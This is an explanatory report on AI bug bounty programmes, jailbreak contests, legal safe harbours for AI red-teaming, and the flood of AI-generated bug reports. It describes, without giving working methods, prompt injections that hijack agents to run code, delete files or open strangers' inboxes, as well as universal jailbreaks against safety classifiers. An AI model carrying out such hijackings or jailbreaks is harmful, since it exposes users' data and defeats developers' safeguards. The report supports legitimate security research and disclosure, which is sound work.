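Only 48 companies, 18 percent of the sample, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers split the relevant passages into 422 excerpts and sorted them by topic. To check consistency, two researchers independently sorted the same 100 excerpts. Their agreement score was 0.816, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

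The study's most striking results come from this small group. The table shows how often the policies include or exclude each type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Total mentions | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of system security, such as access to another customer's data | 29 | 32 | 91% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 22 | 45% |
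| Jailbreaks | 3 | 11 | 27% |
| Hallucination (a model stating something false as fact) | 1 | 7 | 14% |

Piao and colleagues also give the figure for hallucination as 17 percent, but one in seven is 14 percent. The difference hardly matters with so few policies, since one more company accepting jailbreaks would raise their share from 27 to 36 percent. It matters more that each percentage counts only the policies that mention the issue. The 71 percent for prompt injection is ten of the fourteen policies that mentioned it, or less than 4 percent of all 264 companies.

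The low shares don't mean that the other companies would reject such reports. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had no mention of AI flaws in its policy but still repaired one that let a prompt injection run code. Piao and colleagues therefore sorted the companies into three profiles:

- Forty-six companies (17 percent) were "proactive". They said which AI reports they accepted, or gave another channel for them. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encouraged AI reports and explained how to test their products.
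- The "silent" group had 115 companies (44 percent), which accepted security reports without saying whether AI flaws counted.
- The other 103 (39 percent) were "restrictive". This label is somewhat misleading, because 96 of them had no channel for any report and only seven explicitly refused AI flaws.

Among companies that explained why they excluded a type of AI flaw, eight wanted a demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, five said the problem was not reproducible, and only two said they could not patch it. Most of the stated objections were therefore about proving harm or defining what counts as a fault, and clearer rules could partly address them.

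Of the 33 programmes with public prices for AI flaws, 20 used the same prices as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most other flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than the programme's top reward for a conventional one.

Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved 47 of the companies. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26 percent of these incidents and misinformation for another 15 percent, but only about 5 percent of the companies accepted reports of such problems. Academic security research was closer to the policies, since it also concentrated on technical attacks such as model extraction and adversarial examples, but it was often years ahead of them. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, and no company put such attacks in scope until Google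 and Microsoft did in 2023.

The comparison with incidents probably exaggerates the mismatch, because the incident database relies heavily on news reports and journalists notice offensive chatbot answers much more easily than covert data theft. The study also covers policies only up to August 2025, when OpenAI still sent AI safety reports to a separate, unpaid channel.

### The main programmes in 2026

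OpenAI now runs two public programmes. The Safety Bug Bounty covers hijacked agents, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's own secrets, and ways around account bans and other platform controls. Its top reward is $7,500, according to the journalist Tom Quinn. A separate security programme pays for conventional vulnerabilities in products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI raised those rewards in November 2026, and the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. An exceptional critical finding can earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses for report quality and loyalty (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

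Before bonuses, an agent hijacking that counts only as a safety problem pays at most a thirteenth as much as the best security finding. This gives researchers a strong reason to present a prompt injection as a breach of access controls if they can. OpenAI's safety and security teams can move reports between the safety and security programmes.

Google started a separate AI bug bounty programme in October 2025. It pays up to $20,000 for reporting an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Gemini, and up to $15,000 for reporting one that steals sensitive data, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. An exceptional report can earn up to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

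Google pays for what a prompt injection does, which explains why SecurityWeek also lists prompt injections among the exclusions despite the rewards for attacks that use them. Getting Gemini to ignore its instructions earns nothing, but using the same trick to delete a stranger's files may earn $20,000. GitHub similarly pays nothing for showing that outside text can influence the output of its Copilot coding assistant, unless this leads to a concrete breach, such as exposing another customer's code.

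Anthropic separates the two kinds of flaw more strictly. Its security programme covers the company's infrastructure and code, and its rules direct reports about jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations to an email address. The model safety programme pays only accepted applicants, up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, and covers only biological threats. Participants get free access to the model they are testing.

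| Programme | What it pays for | Top reward | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Conventional vulnerabilities in its products | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Model safety problems |
| OpenAI, safety | Agent hijacking and other harmful actions, leaked company secrets, evasion of platform controls | $7,500 | Jailbreaks; hijackings that work less than half the time |
| Google, AI | Changes to victims' accounts, data theft, model theft | $20,000, or $30,000 for exceptional reports | Jailbreaks, hallucinations, injections with no further effect |
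| Microsoft, Copilot | Security flaws that affect other users | $30,000, or more at Microsoft's discretion | Injections that affect only the attacker, leaked system prompts, harmful content |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $35,000 | Narrow jailbreaks and conventional vulnerabilities |

Researchers can also sell some findings to a third party. Mozilla's 0DIN offers $2,500 to $7,500 for an attack that makes an AI application from a company such as Microsoft or OpenAI change data without permission, and $5,000 to $15,000 for one that makes it run commands.

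AI vulnerabilities still account for a small share of what the largest programmes pay out. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* records over $17 million in rewards to more than 700 researchers that year. Only $890,000, or about 5 percent, went to AI vulnerabilities, according to heise's *Google*, a German news report. Microsoft paid more than $20 million across all its products in its latest reporting year, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. The number of researchers paid rose from 344 to 562, partly because Microsoft had begun to pay for serious flaws that were previously out of scope. The average payment per researcher fell from about $49,000 to about $36,000. Widening a programme's scope can evidently increase the number of researchers paid by a larger proportion than the total payout.

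### Contests with a closing date

A company can pay for jailbreaks during a single week instead of all year. The budget is then fixed, everyone attacks the same version of the model, and the company can assign staff to judge the results.

In August 2024, Anthropic invited researchers to attack a safety system it had not yet released, with rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The system used classifiers, which are smaller models that check the main model's inputs and outputs. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the system refused so many harmless requests that it was impractical to use.

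Anthropic opened a more practical version of the system to the public for a week in February 2025. Of the 339 people who took part, four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total. The contest showed that the revised system could be broken and gave an idea of the effort required, which can't be estimated from an unlimited bounty with unknown participation.

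Participants in Google's invitation-only AI event in Tokyo in April 2025 filed over 70 reports and earned more than $400,000, or roughly $5,700 per report. The Gray Swan contest on agent hijacking offered less than $5 in prize money per successful attack. The Tokyo reports described flaws in real Google products. Many of the Gray Swan attacks were variations on one another, against simulated tasks, so they were more useful for measuring and training models than for fixing a particular product.

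The 495 testers in the DEF CON trial of the Allen Institute's model could earn cash by showing that the model's documentation needed to change. Testers could therefore challenge a claim about the model's abilities even if the model itself could not be fixed quickly. Bounties could cover hallucinations in the same way. For example, a company that advertises an error rate of 1 percent on legal questions could pay the first person to show that the true rate is 5 percent.

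Gray Swan relaunched its public contest site for AI agents in October 2026 with $300,000 in prize money, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

### Should companies pay for jailbreaks and harmful output?

Companies have argued since the first AI bug bounties that these programmes shouldn't cover model behaviour. When OpenAI opened its security programme in 2023, it said that safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Brown and Jaycox add that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, and that a model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks.

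Paying for reports of ordinary bad answers is a serious problem because there could be so many. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and says something seriously wrong in one out of 10,000, it gives 10,000 payable answers a day. At $250 each, which the Effective Altruism Forum post gives as OpenAI's minimum safety reward, the chatbot's developer would owe $2.5 million a day for reports of a problem it already knew about. Staff would also have to check the reports. Volume is already a problem for conventional programmes. GitHub split its programme into public and private parts after receiving a large number of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

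But this doesn't justify excluding every jailbreak. Prompt injections are also endless and hard to fix, and companies pay for those that cause enough harm. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* cover abuse risks, meaning harmful uses of a feature that works as designed, even though they describe these risks as "often inherent to product features". Google wanted to hear about them because it could add protections against large-scale misuse without removing the feature. Piao and colleagues took the title of their study from the phrase about inherent risks, but they treat it as a typical reason for excluding content problems.

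The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session holds when a chatbot swears on request, but not when it helps someone make a biological weapon, because the victims are other people. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to accept this, since both pay for biological jailbreaks in restricted programmes. According to the forum post, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that got one of its models to answer five dangerous biology questions. The offer lasted about three months and was open only to approved applicants who signed a non-disclosure agreement. The companies could run similar programmes for other severe harms, such as help with cyberattacks.

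Companies also say other channels are better for content problems. Google has reporting buttons in its products, which record the model and context automatically. Microsoft accepts reports of "AI derived harm" through its normal portal but usually doesn't pay for them. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invites people who find universal jailbreaks related to biological threats on social media to report them.

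These channels only help if somebody reads the reports and acts on them. In December 2026 a security researcher complained that Anthropic does not answer emails about its mistakes. That July, the researcher and collaborators at the Software Engineering Institute, CERT/CC's parent body, had described several ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's chatbots, according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report whose headline claims that a jailbreak still works. This is one person's account and doesn't show how Anthropic treats most reports, but an unpaid channel with no promised response time gives outsiders no way to find out. Piao and colleagues found that 65 percent of policies that mentioned AI included a response-time commitment, compared with 31 percent of the others.

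Critics' most important argument is that these exclusions hide the most common harms. The incident data give this some support, since discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 percent of incidents. Under the forum post's proposal, bounties would cover almost any flaw that could cause substantial harm and isn't simply the user's error. Hallucinations would eventually qualify too, once they become so rare that companies' own tests no longer find new ones.

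AI companies already know that their models can invent facts and repeat stereotypes, so a lack of discoveries is not the main obstacle to reducing the most common harms. The public doesn't know how often these harms occur or whether the models are improving. Piao and colleagues don't argue that bounties should necessarily cover content problems. They recommend that companies track reports and usage, and share data that would let outside researchers study the harm. That would help the average user more than paying for reports of individual bad answers.

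Rewards are best suited to problems that a company doesn't already know about and can check with an agreed test. Twitter's contest shows that bias can qualify. A company could give researchers a copy of the hiring model from earlier sections, a large set of artificial applications and a definition of unfair treatment. It could then pay for the discovery that the model marks down applicants from a particular postcode. It would pay once for the pattern, however many applications showed it.

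### Do bounties reduce risk?

There is good evidence that bounties for ordinary software find many real flaws at a reasonable price. In 2013, Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner studied three years of rewards for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Bounty hunters had found roughly a quarter of the vulnerabilities that each browser's developers fixed, and each programme cost about as much as employing one engineer. Hack the Pentagon was also cheap, at about $1,100 per usable finding.

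Finding flaws makes users safer only if attackers would otherwise have used them and the supply of flaws is limited. Fixing ten serious flaws leaves attackers noticeably less to find in a program that has 50, but makes almost no difference in one that has 50,000. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tested this in 2006 on OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security work. Over seven and a half years, people reported fewer and fewer flaws in the code that had been there from the start, which suggests that the supply was running down, an encouraging result for software that changes slowly.

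The evidence for AI models is mixed. The Gray Swan contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks, but thousands of hours of work in Anthropic's public contest produced only one universal jailbreak against its classifiers. Paying for rare and severe attacks on a specific defence may therefore reduce risk much as it does in software, but paying for one successful injection after another probably won't, unless the developer uses them to make the model more resistant to similar attacks as well.

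Google has published the clearest results from an AI bounty. In the bounty's first year, Google received over 140 reports about generative AI and paid more than $50,000. About one in six reports led a product team to make a change, similar to the rate for Google's other programmes. This works out to around 23 changes at a little over $2,000 each, excluding staff time. Google doesn't say how many attacks these changes prevented.

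According to the forum post, OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded only six reports, with an average payment of $250 over the previous three months. The post suggests that this is most likely because OpenAI's agents are already robust, but that too few researchers may know about the programme, or OpenAI may interpret the rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI doesn't publish how many reports it rejects or why. A short annual summary of accepted and rejected reports would help settle the question and show researchers what to look for.

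No study has measured whether an AI bounty reduces successful attacks on users. According to the forum post, the programmes may make a negligible difference, and companies should investigate this themselves. A company could open one of two similar agents to bounty hunters for six months, then test both with the same set of new attacks. If the agent in the bounty programme resisted them no better than the other, the money might be better spent on permission checks or internal testing.

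Some flaws can't be found through any bounty. Outsiders usually have no access to a model before its release, to its training data or to other people's conversations. A job applicant sees only their own rejection and can't compare it with thousands of others. Harm that builds up over months, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot, doesn't fit into a report with steps to reproduce it. Researchers may also avoid testing that could get them banned or sued, so a company that receives no reports can't tell whether its agent is secure or researchers were afraid to test it.

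## Legal protection for people who test AI systems

Testers look for flaws by doing what an attacker would do, so laws and company rules against attackers can also apply to them. A tester acting in good faith risks a criminal charge, a lawsuit or the loss of the account they need for their work.

### Is it hacking to type words into a chatbot?

The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. It allows prosecutions and private lawsuits. Anyone with an account may use a chatbot, so the question is whether a jailbreak exceeds that access.

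In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, but not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. On that reading, a tester who gets a chatbot to swear has probably not broken the law, because the text box is open to every customer. But the court did not decide whether a written policy can put something off limits or only a technical barrier can. A federal trial court ruled in 2020, in a decision that other courts don't have to follow, that researchers would not violate the CFAA by creating fake accounts on job sites to test for discrimination, even though the sites' terms forbade it.

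The legal risk is much greater if a tester's prompt exposes somebody else's data. A tester whose prompt makes an email agent open a stranger's inbox has obtained information that was off limits, even though the agent fetched it. The CFAA also forbids sending commands to intentionally damage a computer, and it defines damage to include impairing a system's integrity. A company could argue that a prompt that defeats a safety measure impairs the system's integrity. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes the legal analysis of attacks on AI models as complicated.

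Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to use a computer to gain access that the user knows is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person who controls it has not consented to that kind of access, so a prosecutor could cite terms of service that ban jailbreaks as evidence that the developer did not consent. The act has no defence for good-faith research, although the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government was looking at one. Belgium and Portugal already have such defences for people who look for security vulnerabilities and report them promptly.

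American copyright law adds another risk, because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. A tester who breaks encryption to inspect a model's software could violate Section 1201 without copying anything. Asking a chatbot questions doesn't normally circumvent such a measure.

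The table gives the likely position when the company has not given permission.

| Test | CFAA | Computer Misuse Act | DMCA, section 1201 | Terms of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a chatbot to produce forbidden text in the tester's own account | Probably lawful | Unsettled | Probably doesn't apply | Usually a breach |
| Making an agent fetch a stranger's data | Probably a violation | Probably a violation | Probably doesn't apply | A breach |
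| Breaking encryption on the tester's own device to check a model for bias | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Probably a violation | Usually a breach |
| Attacking an open-weight model on the tester's own computer | Lawful | Lawful | Doesn't apply | Depends on the licence |

### Losing an account

Most people who test hosted models are more likely to lose their account than to be taken to court. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other developers prohibited much of the research that had uncovered jailbreaks. A developer can enforce its terms by closing the account or suing for breach of contract. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, warned users whose copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

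Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended. Midjourney had done so most often. Co-author Reid Southen, an artist, had shown with Gary Marcus that Midjourney's model could reproduce copyrighted images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so new accounts cost hundreds of dollars in total, and it also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

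A ban stops all of a researcher's work on that model, not just the test that triggered it. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers therefore test milder attacks than the ones that worry them most, or share their results only with close contacts. Others work on Meta's Llama models, which they can run on their own computers. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who did the research anyway, so it leaves out anyone the risk deterred completely. It also doesn't show how common suspensions are.

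Legal threats are rarer but can follow even harmless conduct. In 2021 Missouri's governor called for the prosecution of a newspaper reporter who had found teachers' Social Security numbers in the source code of a state website and warned the state before publishing. Prosecutors brought no charges.

### A promise not to sue and a promise not to ban

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two commitments to good-faith researchers. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to sue. The developer would state that it considers the research authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under the DMCA, and waive any terms of service that would forbid the work. If somebody else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

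This can work because liability under the CFAA depends on authorisation, which a system's owner can give. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ* adds that a clear statement may also help distinguish a test from a data breach under privacy laws. But a company can authorise tests only of its own systems. If an agent connects one company's model to another's mail service and a third's payment tool, the tester may need permission from all three.

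The second commitment is a technical safe harbour, a promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. With only the first commitment, a researcher would be safe from a lawsuit but could still lose access during a study. The company would also offer an appeals process, restore accounts it had suspended by mistake, and not restrict research because the results might embarrass it.

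In return, researchers would have to test only systems in scope, report vulnerabilities promptly and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. The protection would cover any behaviour that the usage policy forbids, so it could apply to tests for data leaks and to tests of whether a hiring model gives lower scores to applicants from certain postcodes.

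The most important condition is that the company should not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this, so a researcher whose findings embarrassed the company had to trust it to judge them fairly. Under the proposal, researchers could argue in court that they had followed the published rules.

### What has changed since 2024

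OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found the new wording ambiguous. In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre proposed the idea to American policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, arguing that Congress encourages protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

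Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from section 1201 for "trustworthiness" research on AI, including tests for bias. The office refused in October 2024. Its head, Shira Perlmutter, reasoned that the researchers' problems came from companies' control of their online platforms, not from section 1201, and that legislators or another agency might be better placed to help, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the office, had supported an exemption.

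The Copyright Office's refusal helped testers in one respect, because if the obstacle is account rules rather than digital locks, a jailbreak made of ordinary words is unlikely to violate Section 1201 of the copyright law. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes the office's Suzy Wilson as saying that the proposed research "simply is not within the scope of 1201". An existing exemption protects security research, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that researchers who break encryption for other purposes probably still violate the section. The office considers exemptions every three years, so its next decision is due in 2027.

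Since May 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. Someone who tests whether an agent leaks email fits this description well. Someone who tests a hiring model for bias may not, because unfairness is not obviously a security flaw. The policy doesn't stop private lawsuits or bind state prosecutors, and a later administration could withdraw it.

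In January, HackerOne (2026) tried to fill this gap with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that companies can adopt to authorise AI testing and protect the people who do it. The company had offered a similar statement for ordinary security research since 2022. Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the AI version builds on that statement and on the Justice Department's policy. The AI version also covers research on AI safety and unintended behaviour. It protects only people testing the systems of companies that have adopted it.

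AI developers' standard terms still restrict testing. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 bans jailbreaks and prompt injection without its prior authorisation, and OpenAI's terms forbid users to bypass its safety measures. Google's generative AI policy bans attempts to get round safety filters but allows for exceptions on scientific and other grounds. OpenAI also welcomes good-faith vulnerability research and refers researchers to its bug bounty rules. A tester's protection therefore depends largely on a programme's scope, and most programmes exclude ordinary jailbreaks. Protection is limited in the same way at companies outside the AI laboratories. IBM (2025) protects good-faith research into security flaws and vulnerabilities, but its wording, which is close to the Justice Department's, leaves it unclear whether bias research is covered.

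### Testing for child sexual abuse images

No company can authorise a tester to create child sexual abuse images, because a private promise doesn't change criminal law. In the United States, a good motive is not a defence. Prosecutors must still prove that the accused knew what the material was, so it is slightly inaccurate to call this a strict-liability offence, as people commonly do. British law excuses possession for a legitimate reason, but its exceptions for making an image are narrower, and prompting a model to produce an image counts as making it.

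As a result, developers can't directly check whether their safeguards work. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) concedes that the law either blocked companies from testing models for this material or exposed them to serious legal risk, so they could not tell when their safeguards failed.

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a minister make regulations that give authorised testers a defence when they investigate whether somebody has built or adapted a model to create illegal images, or whether an ordinary model can be made to create them. The power also covers extreme pornography and intimate images of adults. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees and suspend it, and the regulations can make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The government intends to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch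 Foundation, according to its press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers make the regulations and authorise particular testers. There is no sign yet that they have done either. Parliament must approve the regulations, but not each authorisation. The act also creates an offence, not yet in force, of making or possessing a model designed or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. Ministers can extend the testing defence to this offence so that authorised testers could examine such models legally.

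An American ruling in August 2026 offers little protection to people who test AI systems. Steven Anderegg faces charges over AI-generated images that depict no real child. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge because the Supreme Court has recognised a right to possess obscene material privately at home. He still faces charges of producing and distributing the images. Testers also produce images, usually on a company's computers, and can't be sure that a model won't reproduce a real child's face. The ruling has no equivalent in British law, as Gullon-Scott (2026) explains in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*.

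Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has proposed that Congress let technology companies test their models for child sexual abuse material without fear of prosecution, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. In January 2026, after Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent, she called in *The New York Times* for immediate hearings on the idea.

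A defence for this kind of testing should be narrower than a general safe harbour. Anyone caught with illegal images could claim to have been testing a model, and the images can harm real children whose likenesses they use. Requiring testers to be authorised in advance makes that claim easy to check. It also excludes independent researchers, but they can do most other AI testing without creating material that is illegal to possess.

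### Would a safe harbour protect malicious users?

Developers worry that criminals would also claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection under a legal safe harbour depends on a person's conduct, not their job title. A court or the company would check afterwards whether the person had followed the published rules. Somebody who stole data or used a jailbreak to commit fraud would have broken them and would get no protection. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* also excludes research done for extortion, and it uses common practice in security research as the reference for disagreements about good faith.

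That works well for lawsuits, because a company has time to investigate before it sues. It works less well for account bans, because a developer may have to stop a dangerous conversation within seconds, and a biosecurity researcher and a terrorist could type the same words. Suppose a developer bans 10,000 accounts a month for requests about weapons, and 50 belong to researchers. If one in ten of the other users falsely claimed to be a researcher, the developer would have to sort 50 true claims from 995 false ones.

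Registering planned tests in advance would reduce this problem, because the developer could then recognise the researcher's account when the tests began. Longpre and colleagues would prefer independent gatekeepers, such as universities or non-profit organisations, to decide who gets access. Each gatekeeper would have its own access keys to the model and be responsible for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan has set a precedent in social media research by acting as an intermediary for access to data on Meta's users.

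The objection is that gatekeepers tend to favour people they know. According to Longpre and colleagues, researchers had the strong impression that contacts inside OpenAI helped applicants get into its access programmes, and some applicants never received an answer. Universities are more independent of the developer, but they may favour their own staff, and the developer could still choose only friendly partners. An artist such as Southen, without the backing of a laboratory or university, might have struggled to find a sponsor.

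Anyone can appeal a suspension, but researchers have no access while they wait for a decision. Longpre and colleagues therefore want developers to publish their criteria, answer within a fixed time and give reasons, and ideally to use independent reviewers.

Developers can set different rules for different tests. Registration is reasonable for attempts to extract instructions for biological weapons, where one mistake could cause great harm. Registration is hard to justify for tests that measure bias or try to hijack an agent with access only to the tester's own accounts, so a developer could permit those tests in its ordinary terms. For tests that need approval, it could publish how many applications and appeals it rejects and why, so that outsiders could check whether it favours researchers with connections.

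## How AI-generated reports strain disclosure and bounties

Bounties and safe harbours encourage people to report flaws, and they work best when finding a flaw takes skill and effort. AI models have removed much of that effort. People who know little about security can send convincing reports of flaws that don't exist, which waste the time of whoever checks them, and people with good tools can find real flaws faster than developers can fix them. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary software.

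### From false reports to real ones at curl

The curl project experienced both effects within a few months. Its bounty opened in April 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to CoClaw, a website that retells Stenberg's announcement of the bounty's closure. That is about $1,150 each. In July 2025 Stenberg wrote that only about 5 percent of that year's reports were real vulnerabilities. Reports then came faster. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* describes seven in sixteen hours in January 2026 ("slop" is a common name for low-quality AI output).

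Stenberg tried several defences, according to the Linux news site LWN. When a form asked whether the finder had used AI, it got honest answers three or four times. Banned users could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it blamed the bounty for "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

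Stenberg reports in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16 percent described confirmed vulnerabilities, slightly more than in 2024. Many others identified ordinary bugs. Together with the 5 percent figure for early 2025, these figures imply that curl was confirming about six times as many vulnerabilities per month as before.

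It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from ending the bounty, because the project also changed its reporting platform twice and AI models got better. Removing the reward could explain why people sent fewer false reports, but it can't easily explain the increase in real ones, much of which probably came from better tools.

### How other programmes responded

In March 2026, Google tightened its bounty for open-source software because many AI-generated reports described made-up ways to trigger a bug or bugs with little effect on security. Google now demands stronger proof, such as a reproduction in its automated testing system, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). In August, Apple capped the number of open reports in its bounty after unchecked AI findings flooded its queue, according to Ticong's *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After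 AI Slop Flood* (2026). Hale reported that GitHub had split its bounty into public and private programmes in July for a similar reason.

The Internet Bug Bounty, the fund that rewarded Satiro for the curl bug, paused its payments in the spring. HackerOne, which runs the fund, said that the discovery of flaws in open-source software had outpaced the capacity to fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. As a result, Node.js, a widely used platform for web applications, could no longer reward people who reported flaws in it.

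Google also cut payments for many individual bugs in its Chrome browser. The top reward for a complete attack on Chrome is still $250,000, and Google expects to pay more in total across its programmes than in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Google evidently expects many more valid reports.

According to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), the security team for PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, published 15 CVEs between 1 July and mid-October 2026. In the same period, it closed 106 reports because they were duplicates, did not describe vulnerabilities or could not be reproduced. If each CVE came from one report, about 12 percent of the completed reports were valid. The team also had a backlog of reports it had not yet judged.

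Some of the closed reports still create work. The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that funds the language's development, hired a developer in September to deal with bugs that are worth fixing but don't qualify as vulnerabilities (Barron, 2026, *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*). Counting these reports as worthless would understate both their value and the time they take.

### The cost of each valid report

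Suppose checking a report costs t on average, a share v of the reports is valid, and the average reward is R. The programme has to check an average of 1/v reports to find a valid one, so each valid report costs R + t/v. The table uses illustrative values of $100 for t and $5,000 for R.

| Illustrative month | Reports | Share valid | Cost of checking | Rewards | Cost per valid report | Flaws to fix |
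|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flood | 100 | 20% | $10,000 | $100,000 | $5,500 | 20 |
| Flood of invalid reports | 1,000 | 2% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 | 20 |
| Flood of valid reports | 1,000 | 20% | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $5,500 | 200 |

Invalid reports nearly double the cost of each valid one, but they don't give developers any more flaws to fix. In the last row, each valid report costs the same as before the surge in reports, yet developers who can fix 20 flaws a month see their backlog grow by 180 a month. The formula measures how much time and money invalid reports waste, but not whether anyone can fix the flaws that valid reports identify.

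Invalid reports raise costs proportionally more for programmes with small rewards. With curl's average reward of $1,150 and the same $100 to check each report, the cost per valid report rises from about $1,800 to $3,150 when the share of valid reports falls from 15 to 5 percent. Checking accounts for $2,000 of that $3,150, so ending the reward would save less than half unless it also discouraged invalid reports.

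### Ways to keep out invalid reports

A programme could require a deposit that it returns only if the report is valid. A finder who thinks their report has probability p of being valid expects to gain pR and lose (1 − p)d, where R is the reward and d is the deposit, so sending it is worthwhile if p is greater than d/(R + d). For a $5,000 reward, a $100 deposit discourages only finders who think their chance of being right is below about 2 percent. For a $250 reward, the same deposit discourages anyone below about 29 percent, including many honest finders who are unsure.

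A deposit equal to the cost of checking a report would also pay for checking every invalid one, so each valid report would cost the programme $5,100 however many invalid ones arrived. But the programme would then make money by rejecting reports, and it already decides whether reports of its own flaws are valid. Deposits would also shut out students, people in poorer countries and anyone who expects no reward, such as volunteers who report flaws to curl.

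Reputation gates limit what people can submit until they have a record of valid reports. They solve the problem Stenberg had with bans, because a new account starts with no privileges. But they also shut out beginners, who may have found something serious. A programme could allow each newcomer one open report at a time, which gives beginners a chance and makes them choose their best finding. Caps work badly for productive experts, who may have to hold back a serious flaw while they wait for decisions on other reports. Ticong reports concern that Apple's cap could delay credible reports.

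Invitation-only programmes accept reports only from people the company has chosen. This raises the share of valid reports, but a company can't know in advance who will find a flaw. Running both a public and a private programme, as GitHub does, is better than closing the public one, provided that somebody still reads the public reports promptly.

Requiring reproducible proof makes the finder do more of the checking. Google's Chrome team now prefers short reports with a test case that triggers the bug and the files needed to confirm it, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. Staff can run such a test case in minutes, whereas Daubois says ruling out a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug. But a reproduced crash may still be harmless, and some of the reports PHP rejected came from tests that ran the language in ways no real website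 does. The requirement also shuts out people who notice signs of a break-in but can't write code to recreate it.

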